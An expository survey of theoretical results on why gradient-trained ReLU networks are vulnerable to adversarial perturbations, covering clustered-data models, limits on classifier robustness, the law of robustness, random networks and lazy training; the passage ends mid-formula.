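# Theories of adversarial vulnerability in ReLU networks trained by gradient descent

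## Adversarial perturbations, ReLU networks and gradient training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change a classifier's prediction. For example, a neural network that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel it after the pixels change by amounts too small for a person to notice.

For some kinds of data, a researcher can construct by hand a network that classifies nearly every input correctly and withstands large perturbations. Training a network of the same kind on samples of that data also produces accurate predictions, but a much smaller perturbation changes them. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) ask why gradient methods learn fragile networks even where robust ones exist. Both networks fit the training examples, so which one training produces depends on the method and its starting point.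 Researchers call a method's tendency to reach certain solutions among the many that fit the data its implicit bias.

Research on adversarial perturbations of deep networks goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x and searched for the shortest change r, in Euclidean length, that would give x + r a chosen wrong label. One of their test cases was MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units made errors on 1.64% of the test digits. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), or about 1.6 in Euclidean length for the whole image, reduced its accuracy on the training set to zero. The direction of the change mattered much more than its size, since Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in the same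 network and noise of 0.3 caused only 5% error.

Adversarial training, the standard defense, only partly removes the weakness. It perturbs examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The top-ranked network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, correctly classifies 93.68% of test images on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 73.71% when an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The defense also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

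### Universal and transferable perturbations

Szegedy and colleagues also found that a perturbation made for one network often fools others, in which case it is called transferable. This held for networks with different numbers of layers or different initial weights, and even for networks trained on disjoint halves of the data. Perturbations made for a network with 200 units per hidden layer fooled one with 100 units per layer on 20.3% of the images, while those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one on only 6.6%.

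A universal perturbation is a single vector that, when added to many different inputs, fools a network on most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such vectors by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current vector failed to fool the network on an image, they added the smallest change that would, then shrank the total back to the permitted size. For each of six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one vector changed the predicted label on 82% to 90% of 50,000 images not used to build it. Each vector had a Euclidean length of 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for a typical image. When the experiment instead limited the change to each pixel, vectors built for one network changed between 39% and 74% of another network's labels.

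Any explanation of adversarial perturbations has to account for why they carry over to networks trained from different initializations and why one perturbation can work on thousands of photographs. The cause more likely lies in the data and training method the networks share than in an accident of one training run or a flaw in the decision boundary near one photograph. The fragility theorems for clustered data are consistent with this, since they show that one vector, constructed from the data alone, fools every network to which training can converge.

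### The network and its training

Most of the theory concerns the two-layer ReLU network

f(x) = Σ_j v_j max(0, w_j·x + b_j).

The input x is a vector of d numbers. Each term of the sum is a neuron with a weight vector w_j, a bias b_j and an output weight v_j. The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active on an input when w_j·x + b_j is positive. The sign of f(x) gives the predicted class, +1 or −1, so a neuron with positive v_j can only push the prediction toward +1.

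As long as the set of active neurons stays the same, f is a linear function of x whose gradient is the sum of v_j w_j over the active neurons. The shortest perturbation that changes the prediction then has length |f(x)| divided by the norm of the gradient, so the network is fragile at x when this norm is large compared with |f(x)|.

The papers differ in which parameters they include and train. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, train all the parameters. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, fix the output weights at equal positive and negative values and train the rest. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, leave out the biases.

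Training adjusts the parameters, collected in a vector θ, to reduce a loss on n labeled examples. For an example x with label y, the quantity q = y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The exponential loss is e^(−q) and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−q)). The total loss L(θ) is the average of one of these over the examples. Neither loss reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights long after the network classifies every example correctly.

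Gradient descent takes repeated steps of the form

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)),

where η is the step size. Gradient flow is the idealization with infinitely small steps, in which θ moves along a continuous path with dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). (The ReLU has no derivative at zero, and the proofs use a generalized derivative there.) Gradient flow is easier to analyze, and most of the theorems are about it.

A theorem about where gradient flow ends up does not imply that an actual training run gets close. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, show this for a network with two neurons and a one-dimensional input, trained on one point at −1 and one at +1. Once both points are classified correctly, gradient flow and gradient descent both converge to the best possible decision threshold, 0. But under gradient descent, for almost every starting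 point, the threshold's distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only like 1/ln t. This is because the threshold is a ratio whose numerator settles at a constant fixed by the initial weights, while its denominator grows like ln t. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

These networks are also homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the parameters by a number c > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The power is 2 when both layers are trainable, because w_j and b_j contribute one factor of c and v_j contributes another, and 1 when the output weights are fixed. Scaling up the parameters therefore makes the network more confident without changing its predictions, so robustness depends only on the direction of θ. The theorems on the outcome of training describe the direction θ converges to while its length grows without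 limit.

### How to measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the probability that a fresh example receives the right label. Robust accuracy at size δ is the probability that it receives the right label and keeps it under every perturbation of length at most δ:

P[ sign f(x + ρ) = y for all ρ with ‖ρ‖ ≤ δ ].

The robust radius is the largest perturbation size that leaves the prediction unchanged for almost all inputs. Li and colleagues take "almost all" to mean that the robust accuracy at that size approaches 1 as the dimension d grows. Frei and colleagues use a coarser definition based only on how the radius grows with d, so two networks whose radii differ by a factor of four count as equally robust. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers perturbations of the training examples, while Frei and colleagues consider fresh examples, which gives a more useful guarantee.

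Length here means Euclidean (ℓ2) length. Image benchmarks often limit the change to each pixel instead (the ℓ∞ norm), and the two scales are easy to confuse. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so shifting each by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.7. The benchmark's separate ℓ2 category allows only 0.5.

### Clusters inside classes

The theorems need data for which a robust classifier certainly exists. The usual choice is a mixture of K Gaussian clusters, called subclasses, with centers μ_1, …, μ_K. To generate an example, one picks a cluster z at random and sets

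x = μ_z + noise,

where each coordinate of the noise is Gaussian with variance α²/d. The first K1 clusters have the label +1 and the other K2 = K − K1 have the label −1. The network sees x and the label but never z.

Min and Vidal used MNIST handwritten digits, labeled only as odd or even, as a test on real data. Each digit is a subclass, so K = 10 and K1 = K2 = 5, and the labels don't distinguish a 2 from an 8. After they subtracted the average image, two pictures of the same digit tended to be strongly correlated, while pictures of different digits had small or negative correlations. This matches the paper's assumptions only loosely, and Min and Vidal note that MNIST does not satisfy them.

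In the mathematical model, the centers are orthogonal or nearly so, and all have the same length. This report sets that length to 1, following Min and Vidal, so two orthogonal centers are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The noise has length about α but spreads over all d dimensions, so its component along any fixed direction is only about α/√d. With α = 1 and d = 1,000, the noise is as long as the center but moves a point only about 0.03 toward any given other center, so the clusters stay far apart.

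Frei and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Vardi and colleagues use centers or data points of length √d. Dividing by √d converts their distances to the unit scale, so a radius of √(d/K) becomes 1/√K and a radius proportional to √d becomes a constant. Frei and colleagues' noise level σ becomes α, and Li and colleagues use α = 1. In Vardi and colleagues' setting, each training example is its own cluster, without noise. Dividing by √d does not convert step sizes or initial weights, because rescaling the inputs also changes how fast the weights move.

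How nearly orthogonal must the centers be? Li and colleagues and Min and Vidal assume exact orthogonality. Frei and colleagues allow some correlation, and on the unit scale their condition is roughly

K · (largest inner product between two centers + 4α ln d/√d + 1/d) ≤ 1/10.

With ten exactly orthogonal clusters and α = 1, this condition holds only from a dimension of about 50 million. With much tighter clusters, of noise length 1/√d, about 3,400 dimensions are enough. The proof needs the condition, but the predicted fragility also appears well outside it. Min and Vidal found it in ReLU networks they trained on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions.

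### Existence, representation and training

Asking why networks are fragile combines three questions: whether any robust classifier exists for the data, whether a network of the given kind can represent one, and whether training finds it. If no robust classifier exists, the fragility comes from the data and no method can help. If one exists but the network cannot represent it, a different architecture is needed. If the network can represent it but training does not find it, a different way of training the same network might be enough.

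Evidence from real images suggests that accurate, robust classifiers exist. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. The smallest such distance in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212 in the ℓ∞ norm, while standard experiments allow perturbations of up to 0.031. Yang and colleagues also proved that if the classes lie at least 2r apart, assigning each point to the nearest class is accurate and withstands every perturbation up to size r. Their measurements cover only the images in the datasets, so very similar images from different classes could still exist elsewhere. For the clustered model, a robust classifier is known to exist. No classifier can withstand all perturbations larger than √2/2 ≈ 0.71, half the distance between two centers, and Min and Vidal (2025) show in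 *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that a simple rule comes arbitrarily close to this limit in high dimension.

A two-layer ReLU network can also represent a robust classifier. Frei and colleagues give each cluster one neuron, with weight vector 4μ_j, bias −2 and an output weight equal to the cluster's label. At its own center, the neuron's value is 4 − 2 = 2. If the centers are orthogonal, its value before the ReLU is −2 at every other center, so it outputs 0 there. Only one neuron is active near each center, and its gradient has length 4, so an attacker starting from a center must move a distance of 2/4 = 1/2 to change the sign. For noisy examples, the proof guarantees robustness within a radius of 1/8, regardless of the number of clusters.

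In the clustered model, the vulnerability comes from training. Gradient flow on the ordinary ReLU network leads to a radius of order 1/√K, or about 0.1 for a hundred clusters. Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbor rule, which gives a new point the label of the closest training example. When the clusters are tight, both classify fresh examples correctly, but fooling the nearest-neighbor rule takes a perturbation of constant length, however many clusters there are. The training set therefore contains enough information for a robust classifier, so too little data cannot explain the network's small radius.

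## How robust any classifier can be

The distance between clusters with different labels limits the robustness of every classifier. Min and Vidal (2025) prove that this limit is √2/2 ≈ 0.707 for the clustered model and that a simple rule nearly reaches it.

### The √2/2 limit

Suppose clusters i and j have opposite labels, and take one example from each with the same noise vector u. The examples μ_i + u and μ_j + u are √2 apart, so the point halfway between them is √2/2 from both. Any label a classifier gives the halfway point is wrong for one of the two examples, so an attacker who may move inputs by √2/2 can cause that example to be misclassified.

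The argument extends to K clusters by counting. Fix u and draw a table with one row for each of the K1 positive clusters and one column for each of the K2 negative ones. Each cell holds the classifier's label at the corresponding halfway point. A positive example fails if its row contains a −1, and a negative example fails if its column contains a +1. If every row contains a −1, all K1 positive examples fail. Otherwise some row holds only +1s, which puts a +1 in every column, so all K2 negative examples fail. Averaging over the noise gives Min and Vidal's Proposition 1:

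P[ the classifier fails at size √2/2 ] ≥ min(K1, K2)/K.

A classifier fails on an example if it misclassifies the example or some permitted perturbation of it. When both classes have the same number of clusters, any classifier fails on at least half of all examples. A classifier that always predicts the class with more clusters fails on exactly min(K1, K2)/K of them, and no classifier can do better at this perturbation size.

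The proof requires only that the clusters are equally likely and share one noise distribution, so the limit holds in every dimension and at every noise level. This limit can be lower than the distances between data points suggest. Two examples from different clusters have independent noise and are typically √(2 + 2α²) apart, which is 2 when α = 1. Half of that distance is 1, well above the limit of 0.707. A finite sample almost never contains two examples with the same noise, but an attacker doesn't need the second one to be there. Measured distances between images, like those of Yang and colleagues for CIFAR-10, can therefore overstate the robustness a classifier could achieve.

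### The nearest-center rule

The Bayes-optimal classifier is the rule with the lowest possible error on unperturbed examples. Here it picks the class with the higher probability given x. The probability that x came from cluster k is proportional to exp(−d‖x − μ_k‖²/(2α²)). In the expansion ‖x − μ_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·μ_k + 1, only the middle term depends on k, so the optimal prediction is the sign of

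f*(x) = Σ_{k ≤ K1} exp(d x·μ_k/α²) − Σ_{k > K1} exp(d x·μ_k/α²).

When d/α² is large, the largest term dominates each sum. The logarithm of a sum of m such terms, multiplied by α²/d, exceeds the largest x·μ_k by at most (α² ln m)/d. With five clusters in each class, α = 1 and d = 1,000, this bound is about 0.0016. So except near ties, f* gives x the label of the center with the largest inner product x·μ_k. This is the nearest center, because all centers have the same length.

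Center μ_i has inner product 1 with itself and 0 with another center μ_j. A perturbation ρ changes the difference between these inner products by ρ·(μ_i − μ_j), which is at most √2‖ρ‖ in size. Changing this rule's prediction at μ_i therefore takes a perturbation of length at least √2/2. Noise typically changes the difference by only about √2α/√d.

Min and Vidal's Proposition 2 makes this precise. For every ν between 2√2 α² ln K/d and √2, f* classifies a fresh example correctly under all perturbations of length up to (√2 − ν)/2 with probability at least

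1 − 2K exp(−dν²/(64α²)).

In one experiment, Min and Vidal used ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions with α = 0.1. For these values, ν = 0.1 gives a radius of 0.657 for all but about three examples in a million. With α = 1, the same guarantee requires 100,000 dimensions because the bound depends on d/α².

The most accurate classifier on this data is also nearly the most robust one, so a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can't explain why an accurate network is fragile. Min and Vidal point out that such a trade-off does exist on some other tasks, where a robust classifier has to be less accurate.

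### Robust ReLU networks

A two-layer ReLU network can work similarly to the nearest-center rule. The one from Frei and colleagues has one neuron per cluster, with weight vector 4μ_j and bias −2. For a fresh noisy example in high dimension, the value before the ReLU is, with high probability, at least 1 for the example's own neuron and at most −1 for every other neuron. A perturbation of length 1/8 changes each value by at most 4 · 1/8 = 1/2, so the example's own neuron stays active, the others stay inactive, and the prediction stays correct. Adding neurons with zero weights gives an equally robust network of any larger width.

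The negative bias keeps a neuron's output at zero until the input's component along its center exceeds 1/2. In the same network with weight vectors μ_j and no biases, an attacker starting from a positive center can subtract s from the component along that center and add s along each of the K2 negative centers. The output then falls from 1 to 1 − (K2 + 1)s, as small contributions from the neurons for the negative clusters add up. It reaches zero at a perturbation length of 1/√(K2 + 1), which is 0.41 with five negative clusters and 0.14 with fifty. With the bias, these small increases leave those neurons at zero, so their number no longer matters.

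A large negative bias also has a cost. At a distance of 1/2 from its center, the example's own neuron falls silent too, which is why this construction stops short of 0.707. A smaller threshold removes the loss. Give each neuron the weight vector μ_j and the bias −τ, with τ = 1 − √2/2 ≈ 0.293. From a center, silencing the example's own neuron takes a perturbation of length 1 − τ = √2/2. If the attacker instead activates m rival neurons, the components of the perturbation along the m + 1 centers involved must add up to 1 + (m − 1)τ. This takes a length of at least

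(1 + (m − 1)τ)/√(m + 1),

which is √2/2 for m = 1, 0.746 for m = 2 and more for larger m. The network therefore reaches the limit exactly at the centers. For a fixed number of clusters, the effect of noise vanishes as the dimension grows.

Vardi and colleagues use one neuron per training example instead. Suppose the examples have length 1 and the inner product of any two is at most c in absolute value, where c < 1. Neuron j has weight vector 2x_j/(1 − c) and bias −(1 + c)/(1 − c), so its value before the ReLU is 1 at its own example and at most −1 at every other. Changing the prediction for any training example then requires a perturbation longer than (1 − c)/4. If the examples are random points on the sphere, and their number grows no faster than a power of d, all inner products stay below 1/2 with high probability, so the perturbation must be longer than 1/8. This construction needs no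 clusters, but it needs a neuron for every training example, and its guarantee doesn't cover new examples.

### Data on which no classifier is robust

For other kinds of data, small adversarial perturbations exist for every classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove this for data on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Let V be the highest density of a class, relative to the uniform density on the sphere, and suppose the classifier assigns that class to at most half of the sphere. Then the fraction of the class's examples that are misclassified, or lie within distance δ of a point with another label, is at least

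1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(d − 1)δ²/2).

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a lower bound on how much a set grows when one adds all points within a given distance of it. The region with other labels covers at least half of the sphere. Among sets that large, a hemisphere grows the least, and in high dimension even a hemisphere grows to cover almost the whole sphere when extended by a small distance. The area farther than that from another label is so small that a class of bounded density can have little of its probability there. For example, if each of two classes is spread evenly over its own half of a 1,000-dimensional sphere, V is 2, and at least 99% of one class is misclassified or within 0.1 of the other label. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

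Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth function g generates each image from a vector z of independent Gaussian numbers. If g changes by at most L times the change in z, and the classifier assigns no class to more than half of the images, a perturbation of length η changes the prediction for a fraction of at least

1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²)).

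At η = 2L this is 83%. If z has many dimensions, the typical length of an image can be far greater than 2L, so the perturbation can be tiny relative to the image. The theorem also implies that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, no smooth generator with a high-dimensional z can describe natural images.

Both proofs require data that are spread out. One assumes a bounded class density, and the other assumes a smooth generator that connects the classes through intermediate images. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) uses transportation-cost inequalities, which also express that data concentrate near every large set. The clustered model lacks this property. When α = 1, d = 1,000 and the examples are rescaled to length 1, a cap containing nearly all of a cluster covers less than 10^−100 of the sphere. This makes the factor V so large that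 the bound is vacuous for small perturbations. A generator for this data would also have to change abruptly between clusters, which rules out a small L.

As estimated so far, these limits explain little of the fragility of real networks. Fawzi and colleagues estimated their bound for CIFAR-10 with a generator trained on the images. It implies that perturbations of 10% of the typical image length can fool any classifier on at least a quarter of the images. But a standard network with an error rate of 3.9% could be fooled on a quarter of the images by perturbations of 0.02%, and an adversarially trained network by perturbations of 0.2%. Both networks were far less robust than the bound allows, though the true limit may be lower because the bound rests on a conservative estimate of the generator's smoothness.

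Shafahi and colleagues separated the two causes with an enlarged version of MNIST that replaces each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. Enlarging the images multiplies all distances by b, and they prove that the best attainable radius grows by exactly the same factor. Relative to image length, the larger images are therefore no harder to classify robustly. But ordinary training produced much more fragile classifiers on them, which they attribute to the weakness of the training process. With adversarial training, the perturbation size needed to fool the classifier doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier.

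Shafahi and colleagues also found that the dataset matters when the dimension is nearly the same. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions and MNIST images enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images are more varied and spread out, which would lower the limit on how robust any classifier can be and explain part of the difference.

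An isoperimetric argument can also apply where a perfect classifier exists. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) study two classes on concentric spheres. A classifier can separate them perfectly using only the input's length. They show that if a classifier makes even a few errors on one of the spheres, most correctly classified points on that sphere lie close to an error. Their theorem does not explain why a trained network makes any errors there. They conclude from it that the remedy is better accuracy.

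### Concentrated data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, make the opposite assumption about the data. They show that a robust classifier exists if each class concentrates in a set of small volume. A classifier robust within radius r also exists if the sets holding nearly all of each class lie at least 2r apart, for the same reason as in Yang and colleagues' result.

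For a pair of clusters in the Gaussian model, the sets are thin slabs. The noise vector has a large norm, but its component along μ_i − μ_j is small, so each cluster lies near a hyperplane perpendicular to that direction. The two hyperplanes are √2 apart, which again gives a radius of almost √2/2. A cluster can be concentrated in this sense even when its examples are far from one another. With α = 1, they are typically √2 apart, which is also the distance between the centers of different clusters.

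Nobody knows the distribution of natural images exactly, so it is unclear whether the impossibility theorems or these existence results apply to them. If the data are concentrated enough for a robust classifier to exist, the impossibility theorems can't explain a network's fragility.

### The law of robustness

One candidate is that the network has too few parameters. The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest ratio between the change in its output and the distance between two inputs. If |f(x)| = 1 and the constant is Λ, no perturbation shorter than 1/Λ can change the prediction. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A universal law of robustness via isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on this constant for models that fit noisy labels. For n examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, the bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

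Λ ≳ ε √(nd/p),

where ε measures how far the training error falls below the noise level. To keep Λ from growing with the amount of data, p must be of order nd. A two-layer network of width m has about md parameters, so it needs roughly one neuron per example. Fitting the same data without smoothness can take far fewer.

The proof, as *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains, compares how likely one function is to fit noisy labels with how many different functions the model can represent. If the inputs satisfy an isoperimetric condition, a smooth function's output typically stays within about Λ/√d of its average, so it can hardly follow random noise in the labels. The probability that one fixed function of this kind fits n noisy labels is roughly exp(−ε²nd/Λ²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms, so probably none of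 them fits unless p is at least of order ε²nd/Λ².

Later work has clarified which conditions the law needs. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the parameters are not extremely large, and they show that three-layer networks with unbounded weights can violate the law. For two-layer ReLU networks, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes this assumption but weakens the bound by one logarithmic factor. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the law to inputs with a weaker form of concentration, given an extra condition on the model's capacity. Without isoperimetry, the lower bound is much weaker. According to the survey of earlier results in *Does Order Matter* (2026), it is of order n^(1/d) for general bounded data, which is only 1.01 for a million examples in 1,000 dimensions.

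The requirement of nd parameters comes from fitting noise. In the clustered model, the cluster determines the label, so the labels contain no noise, and a robust network needs only one neuron per cluster however many examples there are. Min and Vidal's experiment with ten clusters used 5,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. For that data, nd is 5 million, but a network with one neuron per cluster has 10,020 parameters.

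Too few parameters can therefore make a network fragile when it has to fit noisy labels, but this cannot be the only cause of fragility. The law gives a minimum size for a smooth network and does not imply that training a network of that size produces a smooth one. On clustered data, training often fails to produce a smooth network, because the fragility theorems of Frei and colleagues and of Vardi and colleagues hold at every width, even far beyond one neuron per example.

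## Networks with random or barely trained weights

Training starts from random weights, and a network with random weights is already fragile. Its predictions are arbitrary, so fragile here means only that a very small perturbation of the input changes the prediction, not that it makes a correct prediction wrong. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved this for wide two-layer networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*.

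### Why one short step is enough

Take a ReLU network of width m without biases,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x),

where each a_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the coordinates of each w_j are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. Let the input x have length 1. (Bubeck and colleagues use inputs of length √d and smaller weights, which only changes the scale.)

The output is small because the neurons' contributions mostly cancel. Each w_j·x is a standard Gaussian, so each term of the sum has mean 0 and mean square 1/2. For large m, f(x) is therefore approximately Gaussian with variance 1/2, and its typical size is about 0.7 whatever the input dimension.

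The gradient's length, by contrast, grows with the dimension. The gradient equals (1/√m) times the sum of a_j w_j over the active neurons. About half of the neurons are active, and each w_j has a squared length of about d, so the gradient has length of about √(d/2), or 22 when d = 1,000. The two estimates are consistent because a network without biases satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, and the gradient points in a random direction, which in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to x.

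If f were exactly linear near x, the shortest perturbation that changes its sign would have length

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≈ |Z|/√d,

where Z is a standard Gaussian number. With d = 1,000, this is less than 0.021 for half of all random networks and less than 0.062 for 95% of them.

The proof must also show that the gradient hardly changes over such a short distance. The gradient changes only when a neuron switches on or off, which requires w_j·x to be close to zero. A fixed perturbation of length 0.062 switches about 2% of the neurons. But the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights, so the proof has to cover all short perturbations at once. Bubeck and colleagues place a fine grid of points around x, bound the change in the gradient at every grid point, and show that few neurons can switch between a grid point and its surroundings. They need the width to be at least of order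 d log² d and at most about exp(d^0.24).

The experiments used 100 random networks and 100 inputs for each. With one hidden layer and both d and m above 50, a single gradient step changed the sign of the output every time. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, though the deeper ones required larger d and m.

Bubeck and colleagues note that the step can follow the sum of a_j w_j over all neurons, active or not, instead of the gradient. This sum does not depend on the input, so up to its sign it is a universal perturbation for the network. The step has to be only about √2 times as long as the gradient step, because about half of the neurons are active at any given input.

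### Other widths, depths and activations

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that an attacker who follows the gradient continuously from x can change the sign of the network's output along a path of length about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

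Daniely and Schacham's proof requires the gradient to stay long along the path, but allows it to change. A random matrix with far more columns than rows maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of fixed radius, even after most of its columns are deleted. An inactive neuron effectively deletes a column from the next layer's matrix. So whichever neurons switch, the gradient keeps at least a constant fraction of its usual length, and the output moves steadily toward zero and past it. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the layers need not narrow, and Bubeck and colleagues confirmed this for most two-layer networks wider than the input.

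Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, allow layers that widen and narrow in any order. The narrowest layer only has to exceed a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. With ℓ hidden layers, one gradient step succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, and its length relative to the input is at most

C^ℓ √(log(1/δ)/d)

for a constant C. The proof treats narrow layers separately. Everything that reaches the later layers passes through them, so the image of a neighborhood of x has few dimensions there, and a smaller grid can cover it.

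Both of these one-step results for ReLU networks exclude extremely wide networks. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the upper limit on width, so their theorem also applies in the infinite-width limit, where the network becomes a Gaussian process. They show only that f is nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction around x. They split each weight vector into a part along x and a part perpendicular to it. The part along x alone determines which neurons are active at x, and the perpendicular part is independent of it, so they can treat the perpendicular part as freshly drawn when computing the effect of the step. For ReLU networks, their proof implies that a step of length r/√d changes the sign with a probability that tends to P(|Z| < r), so the estimate from the linear approximation is exact in the limit.

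Their theorem covers nearly every activation in use, but for activations other than the ReLU, the size of the input matters. For instance, with max(0, t − 1) and very small inputs, every neuron outputs zero and small perturbations have no effect. Two later papers study convolutional networks: *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

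### How steep a deep random network can be

The theorems above give upper limits on the perturbation an attacker needs. The Lipschitz constant Λ gives a lower limit, |f(x)|/Λ. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, estimated Λ for networks with H hidden layers and no biases, scaled so that each layer preserves the length of its input on average. If the layers are wide enough, of order at least dH⁶(1 + ln H), then with high probability Λ equals

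√(d(1 + ln H))

up to a constant factor. Earlier upper bounds for deep networks of general width grew exponentially with depth. Here, going from one hidden layer to a hundred multiplies the expression by only 2.4. The output for an input of length 1 is still of order 1, so the attacker needs a perturbation of at least order 1/√(d(1 + ln H)). Up to the logarithmic factor, a deep random network is no more fragile than a random linear function.

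With random biases, the lower bound on Λ stays the same, but the known upper bound is larger. For common bias distributions, it is of order √d(√H + √(ln N)), where N is the width.

A steep slope does not always produce an adversarial perturbation. Bartlett and colleagues prove that in networks with at least d³ hidden layers and suitable widths, the output is nearly constant over all inputs of length 1, with probability at least 0.9, so such a network gives every input the same prediction. This happens because each wide random ReLU layer reduces the angle between two inputs. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71° apart after one layer and 60° apart after two. The estimate of Dirksen and colleagues also applies to these networks, so their slope reaches order √d. The gradient must therefore change direction over very short distances, and a large gradient helps an attacker only if it keeps its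 direction for the whole step.

### Lazy training

Trained weights are not random, and training could remove the fragility of random networks as it increases their confidence on the training examples. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with images scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent on the input found an adversarial perturbation a few units long. This is close to the random-network prediction, which is of order 1 on that scale, but it doesn't show that the random initialization caused the fragility.

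For networks that barely move from their start, there is a proof. In lazy training, the weights change so little that the network behaves like a linear model in its parameters. Much of the theory that guarantees successful training of very wide networks relies on this regime. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study the two-layer network described above, with the signs a_j fixed. They allow training to move each weight vector w_j by at most C₀/√m, where C₀ is a constant. The width must satisfy

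max(d^2.4, C₃ log(1/γ)) ≤ m ≤ C₄ exp(d^0.24).

Then for any given input of length 1, with probability at least 1 − γ over the starting weights, one gradient step of order 1/√d on the input changes the prediction of every network within the permitted distance of those weights. So for any distribution of such inputs, robust accuracy at roughly this perturbation size is, with high probability, at most 10%.

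Lazy training can make predictions accurate without making them robust because it can correct the output while leaving the gradient large. Moving a weight vector by C₀/√m changes that neuron's output by at most C₀/√m. Summing these changes over m neurons and dividing by √m gives a total change of at most C₀, which can be enough to correct a prediction because the output starts at about 0.7. The gradient's length starts at about √(d/2) and stays above √d/4 because the movement switches only about √m of the m neurons on or off.

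The theorem does not depend on the labels or the training method, so even adversarial training can't produce a robust network within this distance. In their 2019 convergence proof for adversarial training, Gao and colleagues assume that a robust network exists in a similar regime, and Wang and colleagues suggest this assumption may be wrong.

If C₄ = 1, the theorem's lower limit on width falls below its upper limit only when d exceeds about three million. Unless C₄ is very large, the theorem does not cover MNIST, where d = 784, but Wang and colleagues found the predicted scaling there too. They trained networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, using images of 25 to 784 pixels, and stopped training whenever a weight vector left the permitted region. With 100,000 neurons, full-size images and C₀ = 10, a weight vector of length 28 could move by only 0.03. All the networks had test errors below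 1%, and the gradient step needed to fool them shrank like 1/√d relative to the length of the image vector.

They also trained networks adversarially, forcing the weights back into the permitted region after every step. In networks of width 1,000, robust accuracy dropped to zero once the perturbation size slightly exceeded 5/√d, or 0.18 for full-size images of length 1. They then fixed the perturbation size at 0.2 and let the weights move further. Once the permitted movement slightly exceeded 25/√m, adversarial training produced networks that withstood every attack in the test. At width 1,000, 25/√m is 0.8, less than 3% of a weight vector's starting length. So robust networks existed just outside the lazy region, at least for this easy task.

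### How much of the random start remains

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, use exact formulas to compare several kinds of training on a regression problem. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is a quadratic function f*(x) = x·Bx − tr B, and the data are unlimited. The width and the input dimension grow in proportion. Sensitivity is the average squared length of the network's gradient divided by the same average for the target, so a value of 1 means the network is as sensitive as the function it should learn.

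With a quadratic activation, the sensitivity before training is

(1 + ‖Γ‖²)/‖B‖²,

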